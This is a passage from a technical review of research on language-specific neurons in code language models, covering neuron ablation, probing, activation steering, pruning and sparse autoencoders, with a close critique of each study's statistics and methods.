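The rule also compares raw scores across languages, and these scores may differ for reasons unrelated to any one neuron. The loss in the formula is a sum over all tokens in a sample, so longer samples could produce larger gradients. If every Python score were 1.5 times too high, neurons that matter equally in all five languages would count as Python neurons. Dividing each score by the average for its language would prevent this.

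### Perplexity in 11 programming languages

Tang and colleagues had good results with LAPE on natural languages. In Llama 2 70B, GPT-4 rated the model's French answers 4.19 out of 10. The rating fell to 2.50 when they removed the French neurons, but was 4.22 when they removed random neurons instead. Removing the French neurons also harmed a related language, lowering the Spanish rating from 3.51 to 2.29. Chinese and Japanese shared about 25% of their neurons.

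Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used English Wikipedia articles and GitHub code in C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, with up to 50,000 documents per language. LAPE normally selects a different number of neurons for each language, so they used the same number for each, starting at about 400. They then set one language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity in all 12 languages. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions.

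When Kargaran and colleagues removed 400 neurons selected for one programming language from Llama 3.1, the removal generally affected that language most and had little effect on the others. For most languages, this difference grew as they removed more neurons. It stayed small for C#, Java, C++ and HTML, and they conclude that finding neurons specific to one language is not feasible when that language closely resembles several others.

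They base this on a separate measure of similarity. For 581 code snippets with versions in seven languages, they checked how often a snippet's vector was closer to that of its own translation than to that of any other snippet. C# matched the other languages best overall, slightly ahead of Java and the rest of the C family. HTML was not among the seven, so this measure can't explain its result. However, HTML files often contain JavaScript, which could have a similar effect.

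The method worked much less well in CodeLlama. Removing a programming language's neurons barely changed the model's perplexity on that language, and when Kargaran and colleagues removed more than 12,500, this sometimes harmed other languages more than the targeted one. Only English had clearly separate neurons. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because its later training consisted mainly of code.

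Tang and colleagues found 836 English-specific neurons in Llama 2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six natural languages. English prose is easy to separate from 11 programming languages but hard to separate from French and Spanish. Whether a neuron is language-specific therefore depends partly on the other languages in the comparison. For example, a neuron for curly braces might look specific to Java if Java were compared only with Python and Ruby, but not if the comparison included C# and Go.

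In both Llama-based models, which have 32 layers, most of the selected neurons are in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons that LAPE selected for only one programming language are mostly in layers 29 to 31, and Llama 3.1 has more of these than CodeLlama. The last layers turn the model's internal state into a choice of token, so Kargaran and colleagues think neurons there can affect one language's output without disturbing the others.

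They report no comparison with switching off random neurons. The differences between languages are still informative, since general damage to the model should affect all of them, but some languages may be more fragile than others.

### Removing neurons in Llama and Qwen

Yin and colleagues tested the model on HumanEval-X, which has the same 164 programming problems in several languages, using C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. The model writes three programs for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one passes all the unit tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each language after they removed that language's neurons or, as a control, the same number of random neurons.

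| Model and language | Neurons removed | Before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Java | 1,008 | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, C++ | 1,931 | 79.3% | 40.2% | 73.2% |
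| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Java | 1,809 | 76.8% | 40.2% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Python | 9,400 | 76.8% | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Go | 6,110 | 71.3% | 4.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, JavaScript | 1,463 | 98.2% | 79.9% | 94.5% |

The chosen neurons did more damage than random ones in all ten cases. To see which differences are larger than chance, we can estimate the sampling error. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 164 problems and a score of 46%, it is 3.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5.5 points, so a difference needs to be about 11 points before it is clearly more than noise. (This treats the two scores as independent. Both runs use the same problems, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller.)

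Go's 30.5-point drop in Llama is far outside this range. The result for Python in Qwen is much weaker than it looks, because removing 9,400 random neurons also cut the score from 76.8% to 54.9%. Removing the chosen neurons instead lowered the score by only 11 points more.

Removing random neurons can also be surprisingly harmful, and the harm varies a lot. In Llama, removing 2,290 random neurons cut the JavaScript score by 38.8%, but removing 4,656 cut it by only 8.9%. A few neurons may be critical for everything, in which case the damage would depend on whether the random set includes them. Yin and colleagues, like Wilam, report only one value for each random comparison.

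Zero ablation may also cause some of the damage. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which studies natural languages, replaces activations with a language-neutral average instead of setting them to zero.

Yin and colleagues tried LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B too, and it failed. Removing its Python neurons cut the Python score by 7.7%, compared with 82.9% for PLS, and removing its Java and JavaScript neurons raised the scores for those languages. They conclude that measuring activity alone is not enough. This comparison favors PLS, because PLS selects neurons by their estimated effect on the loss, and ablation measures a closely related effect.

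This seems to conflict with Kargaran and colleagues' results for the same model. But they measured perplexity, which can reflect a slight worsening on every token, while a pass rate changes only when a program starts or stops working. The two studies also compared different sets of languages and removed different numbers of neurons.

### Damage to related languages

The next table shows how removing one language's neurons affected another language. Each value is the change relative to the original score.

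| Neurons removed | Score measured | Llama | Llama, random | Qwen | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Python | −3.9% | +3.9% | −7.1% | −12.7% |
| Python | JavaScript | −77.6% | −8.9% | −1.2% | −16.1% |
| C++ | Java | −35.8% | −14.8% | −23.8% | −0.8% |
| Java | C++ | −9.0% | −24.3% | −6.2% | +0.8% |

Removing Llama's Python neurons hurts JavaScript nearly as much as Python, where the drop was 82.9%. Yin and colleagues point out that both are dynamically typed scripting languages, in which programmers don't have to declare the type of each variable. But removing Qwen's Python neurons had almost no effect on JavaScript, so the similarity between the languages can't be the whole explanation.

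The 1.5-times rule could partly explain this, since it admits neurons like E in the example. If Python's scores were too high in general, many of Llama's Python neurons would be neurons for code of any kind. Removing them did more damage than removing random neurons in all five languages, as we would expect in that case. There were more than 14 times as many Python neurons as Go neurons, which Yin and colleagues attribute to stronger activations on Python code.

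C++ and Java share much of their notation, including braces, semicolons and type declarations, and removing the C++ neurons harmed Java in both models. In Llama, the Java score fell to 31.7%, compared with 42.1% after random neurons were removed, a borderline difference. The evidence from Qwen is stronger, with a Java score of 58.5% compared with 76.2% after random removal. The reverse effect is weak, and removing Llama's Java neurons hurt C++ less than removing random ones did.

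Some neurons classed as specific to C++ probably support notation that Java shares, or knowledge of programs common in both languages. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could create an artificial language by rewriting Java programs with Python-style indentation instead of braces, leaving the library calls unchanged, and then test whether switching off the C++ neurons still harms performance.

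Yin and colleagues also found a language-agnostic set of neurons highly active in all five languages. Removing the set (12,087 neurons in Llama and 27,086 in Qwen) reduced every score to 0%. They take this as confirmation that the neurons encode universal programming constructs. But in their results table, removing equally many random neurons cut the scores by between 49% and 77%, and a model that can no longer produce any coherent text would also score 0%. Measuring perplexity on English prose after removing the neurons would show whether the damage is limited to code.

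### Has the model lost Go's grammar?

The unit tests record only whether a program works. Here are four ways the model could fail if we removed its Go neurons and asked it for a Go program.

| Output | Parses as Go | Parses as Python | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go with a missing brace | no | no | grammar |
| Go that calls a nonexistent function | yes | no | library knowledge |
| A correct Python program | no | yes | choice of language |
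| Go with the wrong algorithm | yes | no | problem solving |

HumanEval-X counts all four as the same failure. Running the outputs through parsers for Go and the other languages would separate the first three fairly well. If nearly all the failed programs still parsed as Go, the 315 neurons would have little to do with Go's grammar. Yin and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run this test. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), which studies code generation in languages with very little training data, already counts syntactic and semantic errors separately.

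A pass rate can also make a small loss look like a total one. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would write a correct program 37% of the time (0.99^100). If its accuracy per token fell to 97%, it would do so only 5% of the time. These pass rates are close to the Go scores before and after the ablation, yet the model would still choose the right token almost every time. Go is also a strict language, since its compiler rejects programs with an unused variable or import.

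The experiment with natural languages hints at what such neurons do. After Tang and colleagues removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, Llama 2 answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. The Chinese parts of their example remain readable, so the removal seems to have damaged the model's control over script and language more than its knowledge of Chinese grammar. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, takes a similar view in its title.

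### Changing the language without removing neurons

If the choice of language is separate from knowledge of its grammar, it should be possible to change one and leave the other intact. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) tested this for Python and C++ in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. They averaged a model's hidden states over prompts for each language and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction *v*, which they added to the hidden state at every token while the model was writing:

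- new hidden state = old hidden state + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the change. The tests covered CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On prompts that named no language, the models nearly always wrote Python, and adding the C++ direction made C++ much more common. Steering sometimes worked even when the prompt asked for the other language. The effect was weaker in Llama. In a test on plotting libraries, large values of α made the output repetitive or incomplete. A language model judged which language or library each output used, so the results don't show how many of the programs parsed or worked.

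Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) used unit tests in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They treat the model's internal state *Z* as approximately a sum:

- *Z* ≈ *Z*₀ + *Z_F* (what the program computes) + *Z_L* (its language) + *Z_S* (its strategy, such as recursion)

Each prompt ended with the same text, whatever the task. After the model had processed the prompt, Christensen and colleagues blocked its access to the task description, so it had to rely on the keys and values (the vectors used by attention) that it had computed for the shared text. The researchers changed these vectors to specify a new language, using differences they had measured on other functions. For example, they could estimate the change for Haskell without asking the model to write the target function in Haskell.

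This worked in two versions of Gemma 4, in Qwen3.6-27B and in a recurrent model, RWKV-7. The researchers could also start from a prompt that specified neither a function nor a language, add one change for the function and one for the language, and usually get a program that passed six unit tests. The same changes failed in Pythia 6.9B, which has had little training on code. The researchers chose four tasks that the models could already solve without access to the description, so the success rates may not carry over to harder tasks.

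The separation between languages was imperfect. When researchers used Haskell examples to make Gemma write an iterative Java program, it produced valid Java in a style closer to Haskell's.

These changes select a language, but the rest of the network still has to supply its grammar. Removing Yin and colleagues' Go neurons could therefore have damaged either the signal that selects Go or the parts of the network that write it. To test which, one could remove the neurons and then add a direction for Go to the hidden state. If the model started to write working Go again, the neurons had mainly carried the signal that selects Go.

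Steering with a direction can be as selective as steering a set of neurons. When *LangFIR* (2026) removed two directions per layer in Llama 3.1 8B for a natural language such as Polish, the model's loss rose mainly in that language. But a direction involves many neurons, so neither kind of steering shows that individual neurons are specific to a language.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

The reverse question is how much of a model one can prune and still keep a given language. Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, removed half the weights of CodeLlama 13B. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input on 128 samples, and set the lowest-scoring weights to zero. They did this four times, with samples from a different language each time. The table shows the percentage of problems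 each version solved, with ten attempts per problem.

| Language of the samples | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 71.0% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 67.7% |
| Python | 61.0% | 55.2% | 54.2% | 59.3% |
| Java | 56.1% | 60.1% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| C++ | 56.0% | 54.2% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| JavaScript | 56.7% | 55.7% | 50.9% | 60.2% |

Puccioni and colleagues describe the pruned versions as strongly language-specific, but the differences are small. Each language does best in the version pruned with matching samples, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if all four sets of samples were equally good for every language. But the advantage over the next-best version is only 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and the version pruned for Python still solves 55.2% of the Java problems. This suggests either that most of the weights that matter for one language also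 matter for the others, or that the model has enough spare weights to keep those needed for all four.

Yin and colleagues instead fine-tuned only the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that contain a language's neurons. They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights. For Python, their method raised the score from 36% to 46%, while LoRA raised it to 42%. For JavaScript, LoRA did better (52% against 44%). Scores in the other languages fell by 2.6% on average with their method and by 7.0% with LoRA.

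All these scores are multiples of 2%, so there were probably 50 problems per language, and the advantage for Python may amount to two problems. Yin and colleagues also say they trained whole modules, such as a layer's linear maps, but this doesn't fit their numbers. They report training only 0.03% of the weights for Go, or about 2.4 million, which is fewer than the smallest such map in this model contains. The percentages for all five languages instead fit about 8,200 weights per neuron, as if they had trained only the neurons' own weights. If so, the result is closer to a test of the neurons themselves, but it still lacks a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

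## Why do studies point to different neurons and different layers?

Studies of the same model can name different neurons for the same property, partly because many different sets of neurons carry enough information to recognise it, and each ranking method picks one of them. For example, LAPE and PLS each produced a list of Python neurons for Llama 3.1 8B, and removing the neurons on the PLS list did far more damage. If a model stores syntax along directions that combine many neurons, any list of single neurons will also be somewhat arbitrary. Studies that report different layers have often asked different questions about syntax.

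### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on the top neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that the result depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. They compared three ways to rank the 768 hidden-state dimensions in a layer of multilingual BERT for properties such as tense, number and gender:

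- **Linear** uses the weights of a linear probe. It is a slightly modified version of the method that Sharma and colleagues applied to code.
- **Gaussian** assumes that activations follow a bell curve. It adds one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the classifier.
- **Probeless** uses no probe, only the differences between class averages, like Sharma and colleagues' second ranking.

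They tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier, and also tried the neurons in random order and in reverse, with the supposedly worst first. In almost half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the best-first order beat the random order, which beat the reverse. In the others, one classifier did better with random or reversed neurons than the other did with its own top neurons. The Gaussian classifier was often more accurate, partly because it memorised which label went with each word.

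For small sets, the linear classifier even did better with neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with neurons from its own ranking. If the same is true of code models, the smallest sets found by linear ranking, such as UniXcoder's 29 neurons, may not be the best sets of that size.

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons. Setting them to zero had little effect. In most cases, they could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the output. They then moved the top neurons' values towards their average for another class, for example from singular to plural, and counted how often the model predicted the same word with only that property changed. The table shows the results for Spanish number in layer 12, at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping.

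| Ranking | Neurons changed | Predictions with only the number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 150 | 23% |
| Gaussian | 140 | 16% |
| Probeless | 80 | 40% |

Probeless did best in most of these interventions, although it usually came last when they judged the rankings by probe accuracy. They conclude that it tends to pick neurons the model uses. But Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their class averages, and the intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of that same difference. Probeless therefore picks the neurons that the intervention moves furthest, which could explain part of its advantage. The changes were also large, with the top neuron moving by eight times that difference.

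### How far ranking methods agree

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on three text models. Three were the rankings above, with ElasticNet as the linear one, and two were probes with only an L1 or only an L2 penalty. The sixth, IoU, is the Jaccard similarity between the tokens for which a neuron is above a threshold and the tokens in the class. The table shows how many neurons different methods had in common among their top 10 to 50 for parts of speech in BERT.

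| Methods | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless and ElasticNet | 66% |
| L1 and ElasticNet | up to 64% |
| Probeless and L1 | 55% |
| Probeless and IoU | at most 30% |
| L2 and any other method | at most 29% |
| Random selection and any method | under 3% |

According to the abstract, the methods share over 60% of their rankings, but only two pairs in the table do. The overlap between L1 and ElasticNet is less informative because ElasticNet includes the L1 penalty. The overlap between Probeless and ElasticNet is better evidence, since Probeless trains no classifier. L2 probably differs because it favours groups of correlated neurons.

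Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign that a neuron ranking is good, but they acknowledge that several similar methods could agree with each other and make a better one look worse. They also say that there is no single correct set of neurons to compare rankings with.

Their probes were accurate even with randomly chosen neurons, so probe accuracy reveals little about a ranking. A probe that decided whether a word belonged to a given part of speech reached 81% accuracy with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 95% to 98% with the top 100 neurons from four of the ranking methods.

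### Why a sufficient set need not be the only one

Parts of speech depend mostly on single words, but similar results hold for phrase structure. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) trained probes to decide whether each word in an English sentence begins, continues or ends a phrase, or forms one by itself. With all of RoBERTa's neurons, the probe was right 95.9% of the time. It did almost equally well with the top-ranked, the bottom-ranked or a random selection of neurons. About 20% to 30% of the neurons were enough to match the full set, or roughly 2,000 to 3,000 if the total is 9,984.

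Arps and colleagues conclude that syntax is heavily distributed across neurons. The success of the bottom-ranked neurons does show that the top ones aren't the only ones with the information. But they may hold copies of it and not separate pieces, as in this made-up example:

| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| `while` (keyword) | 1 | 1 |
| `total` (identifier) | 0 | 0 |

If neurons A and B always have the same activation, a probe needs only one of them. One study could report A and another B, and both would have found a minimal set. An L1 penalty doesn't determine which neurons the probe uses, because a weight of 2 on one neuron incurs the same penalty as a weight of 1 on each. With ten such pairs, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good sets of ten neurons, and two sets chosen at random would share five neurons on average.

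Duplicate neurons in real models are rarely identical, so small changes in the training data or the settings can determine which copy ranks higher. Even studies that use ElasticNet set different penalties. The comparison of six methods used 0.01, the study of phrase structure used 0.001, and the redundancy study of code models used 0.00001.

Duplicates complicate another finding in the study of phrase structure. To separate grammar from meaning, Arps and colleagues replaced up to two-thirds of the words with others that had appeared in the same grammatical context, which produced nonsense with a mostly intact structure. A probe trained and tested on this text was still right 90.2% of the time, but its top neurons overlapped little with the original ones. The researchers infer that different neurons capture syntax and meaning. With duplicates, however, the ranking of neurons might change almost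 as much between two samples of ordinary text. Comparing two such samples would show how much of the change comes from removing the meaning.

### Two probes for syntax

Probes can disagree about layers because they test different kinds of syntactic knowledge. Yin and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the type of AST node that a token belongs to, such as a function definition or a loop. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum near layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B and near layer 36 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and then rose again. Wilam trained probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to distinguish 24 Python constructs from stray uses of their keywords, and found accuracies between 97.6% and 99.7% in all 28 layers.

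| | Yin and colleagues | Wilam |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What type of node does this token belong to? | Is the construct present, or only its keyword? |
| Possible answers | many node types | two |
| Token | every token in the program | last token of the prompt |
| Activations | hidden state | MLP output |
| Lowest accuracy | in the middle layers | high in every layer |

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose a middle layer represents `for` and `while` loops in the same way but keeps both separate from strings and comments. The node-type probe could then do no better than chance at telling the two kinds of loop apart, while a probe that separates real `while` loops from the word "while" in a string would still classify every case correctly.

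Yin and colleagues similarly suggest that the middle layers represent what code does and retain less of its exact syntax. They compared each program's average hidden state with those of a version with renamed variables and a translation into another language. The similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen, and the two low points for syntax fall within these ranges. Comparing unrelated programs too would make this evidence stronger, because the vectors in those layers might be similar whatever the programs do.

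The proposed explanation for the rise in accuracy in the last layers is that the model has to write valid code. The probe results support this only indirectly, because the probe labels the current token while the model is predicting the next one. The high accuracy in early layers may partly reflect how tokens are spelled, since a number, for example, nearly always belongs to a constant.

Wilam's accuracies also call for caution. The two kinds of prompt may end differently, and the main text doesn't give their proportions. *CSP-Atlas* had roughly 30 construct prompts for every contrast prompt. If the probes' data had the same ratio, a probe that always predicted "construct" would be right about 97% of the time.

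### The token and the model

The token a researcher reads can matter as much as the layer. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied variable roles, which describe how a variable behaves in a program. For example, a "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. The researchers edited programs to remove a variable's role and tested whether a probe scored the original higher than the edited version. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

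| Where the probe reads | Correct comparisons across models |
|---|---|
| At the variable itself | 50–59% |
| At the end of the statement | 79–92% |
| At an extra mention of the variable, inserted after the statement | 86–92% |

In the line `best = max(best, latest)`, a generative model processes the first `best` before it reaches `max`. A researcher who examined the activations at only that token could wrongly conclude that the layer contains no information about the role.

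Results also differ between models when the test stays the same. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) describes a search for MLP neurons that represent phrases or sentences in six text models. These neurons were mainly in later layers in the Llama and GLM models, but mainly in early layers in Gemma. Arps and colleagues found phrase structure most readable in the middle layers, and information about it appeared in earlier layers in RoBERTa than in BERT.

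Wilam argues that the layer where code syntax is represented also depends on the model, and presents this as a test of Yin and colleagues' conclusion that lower layers encode syntax. But Wilam bases this argument on which layer has the highest concept fraction, a measure that differs from probe accuracy and depends on a fixed threshold.

### Accurate probes without concept-only neurons

Wilam's probes remain accurate even for constructs with fewer than about 20 concept-only neurons, where removing those neurons has no measurable effect. The probes can remain accurate because they can add up many small differences.

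Suppose each of 400 neurons has an average activation of 0.22 when a construct is present and 0.20 when only its keyword is present. Each neuron's activation varies randomly around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The activations rarely exceed Wilam's threshold of 0.5, so none of the neurons counts as concept-only. A single neuron can identify the construct only 54% of the time.

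If we add up all 400 activations, the average totals differ by 400 × 0.02 = 8. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √400 × 0.1 = 2. The average totals are four standard deviations apart, so a cut-off halfway between them gives the right answer 97.7% of the time.

Wilam also compared the probes with the neuron sets directly. For each of the 276 pairs of the 24 constructs, Wilam calculated the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights and the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of concept-only neurons. The correlation between these measures peaked at 0.645 in layer 20. Constructs with similar probes therefore tend to share neurons, but even at the peak, one measure accounts for only about 42% of the variance in the other (0.645²).

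Wilam's explanation is that the probes also use many neurons below the threshold. Duplicate neurons could contribute too. If two probes rely on different copies of the same neuron, their weights will be less similar even though they use the same information. The sets of concept-only neurons don't have this problem, because a set includes every copy that passes the threshold.

### Looking for directions instead of neurons

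If a feature lies along a direction that combines many neurons, choosing a better ranking won't find a neuron that stands for it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for such directions. Unlike an autoencoder that compresses its input, an SAE can have more features than the input has dimensions, but, as *Position* (2025) explains, only a few of them can be active at a time. For an activation vector *x*, a typical SAE computes:

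- features: *f* = ReLU(*W*₁(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂)
- reconstruction: *x̂* = *W*₃*f* + *b*₁
- training loss: |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ|*f_i*|

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Each column of *W*₃ is the direction of one feature.

The earlier example with two neurons and three features shows what an SAE can gain. If its weights are those three directions and its biases are zero, it produces:

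| Present | Neurons 1 and 2 | Loop feature | String feature | Import feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| string | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| import | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| loop and string | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three properties, but each SAE feature responds to only one. In the last row, the right SAE features activate at half their proper strength, so the reconstruction is half the original vector and the other half is error.

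SAEs trained on general-purpose models find features that seem to concern code syntax. A random sample of features from Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) includes one from layer 5 labelled as occurrences of the "namespace" keyword in code. A language model wrote the label from examples of text where the feature was active, so the label has much the same weakness as a neuron's list of top words. Testing the feature on comments and strings that contain "namespace" would show whether it responds only to the keyword or to the word in any context.

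### SAE features for variable roles

Vasson and colleagues tested SAEs more systematically on variable roles, a property of code that concerns behaviour more than syntax. They used existing SAEs for five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The table shows how well four methods recognised the 11 roles. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a variable with the role higher than one without it, and 0.5 is chance. The last column is the share of cases in which the original program scored higher than an edited version without the role.

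| Input | AUROC | Original scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 0.91 | 81–88% |
| SAE reconstruction of the hidden state | 0.86–0.88 | 74–78% |
| 64 SAE features | 0.85–0.88 | 72–75% |
| Best single SAE feature | 0.72–0.78 | 62–71% |

No single feature matched the whole hidden state for any role. The reconstruction also lost some information needed to detect the edits. A simple classifier using only the program text got 75% of these comparisons right, about the same as the probes on the reconstruction. Even the probes on the full hidden state classified 68% to 71% of the edited programs as having the role, so a probe can get a comparison right and still misclassify the edited program.

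The features also had broader meanings than the variable roles. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active both when a program updated a minimum and on prose about finding the lowest fares. Vasson and colleagues then added feature directions to the model's hidden state while it wrote code. This often changed the roles but broke the program. When they counted only programs that passed their tests, the features had no clear overall advantage over random directions.

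These results show that individual SAE features can be incomplete, but not that neurons would do better, because the comparison doesn't include single neurons.

### SAE features against neurons

Arora and colleagues did compare the two, on English subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb and kept the top ones as a circuit. Then they replaced all the other units with their averages and measured the circuit's faithfulness:

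- faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(none))

Here *m* is the score of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, and "none" means that every unit is set to its average value. If *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 for none and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. They also removed only the circuit to check that the preference for the correct verb disappeared.

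With Integrated Gradients as the ranking method, the circuits needed somewhat more MLP hidden units than SAE features. The researchers then ranked units with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when estimating each unit's effect. About 200 hidden units then gave almost perfect results, comparable to SAE features. This total counts a neuron again at each word where it appears in the circuit, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

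Part of the apparent advantage of SAEs therefore came from the ranking method. But the sentences followed four simple templates, and the researchers used SAEs of only one size for Llama, so the result may not hold for code or for better SAEs.

Arora and colleagues also list several objections to learned features. An SAE leaves a reconstruction error that its features can't explain, and training one takes extra computing power. Features can also split, so that a larger SAE might have separate features for `for` and `while` where a smaller one has a single loop feature. In absorption, a general feature is inactive on some of its cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a keyword feature might be inactive on `return` because there is a separate `return` feature. A list of SAE features can therefore depend on the size and training of the SAE, just as a list of neurons depends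 on the ranking.

Wilam uses thresholded neurons partly because SAE features have no built-in correspondence between models. Neurons don't have one either, so neuron 300 in Qwen doesn't correspond to neuron 300 in DeepSeek. Wilam compares the models by the share of concept-only neurons for each construct, and a researcher could calculate the same share for SAE features.

Neurons may also be less polysemantic than they look. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalising across related patterns. For example, a neuron active on `for`, `while` and the function `map` would look mixed in a list of token types but might represent repetition. Wilam's prompts could help test this if they also included repetition without a loop keyword. Running the best hidden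 unit and the best SAE feature on the same prompts would also allow a direct comparison of the two on code.
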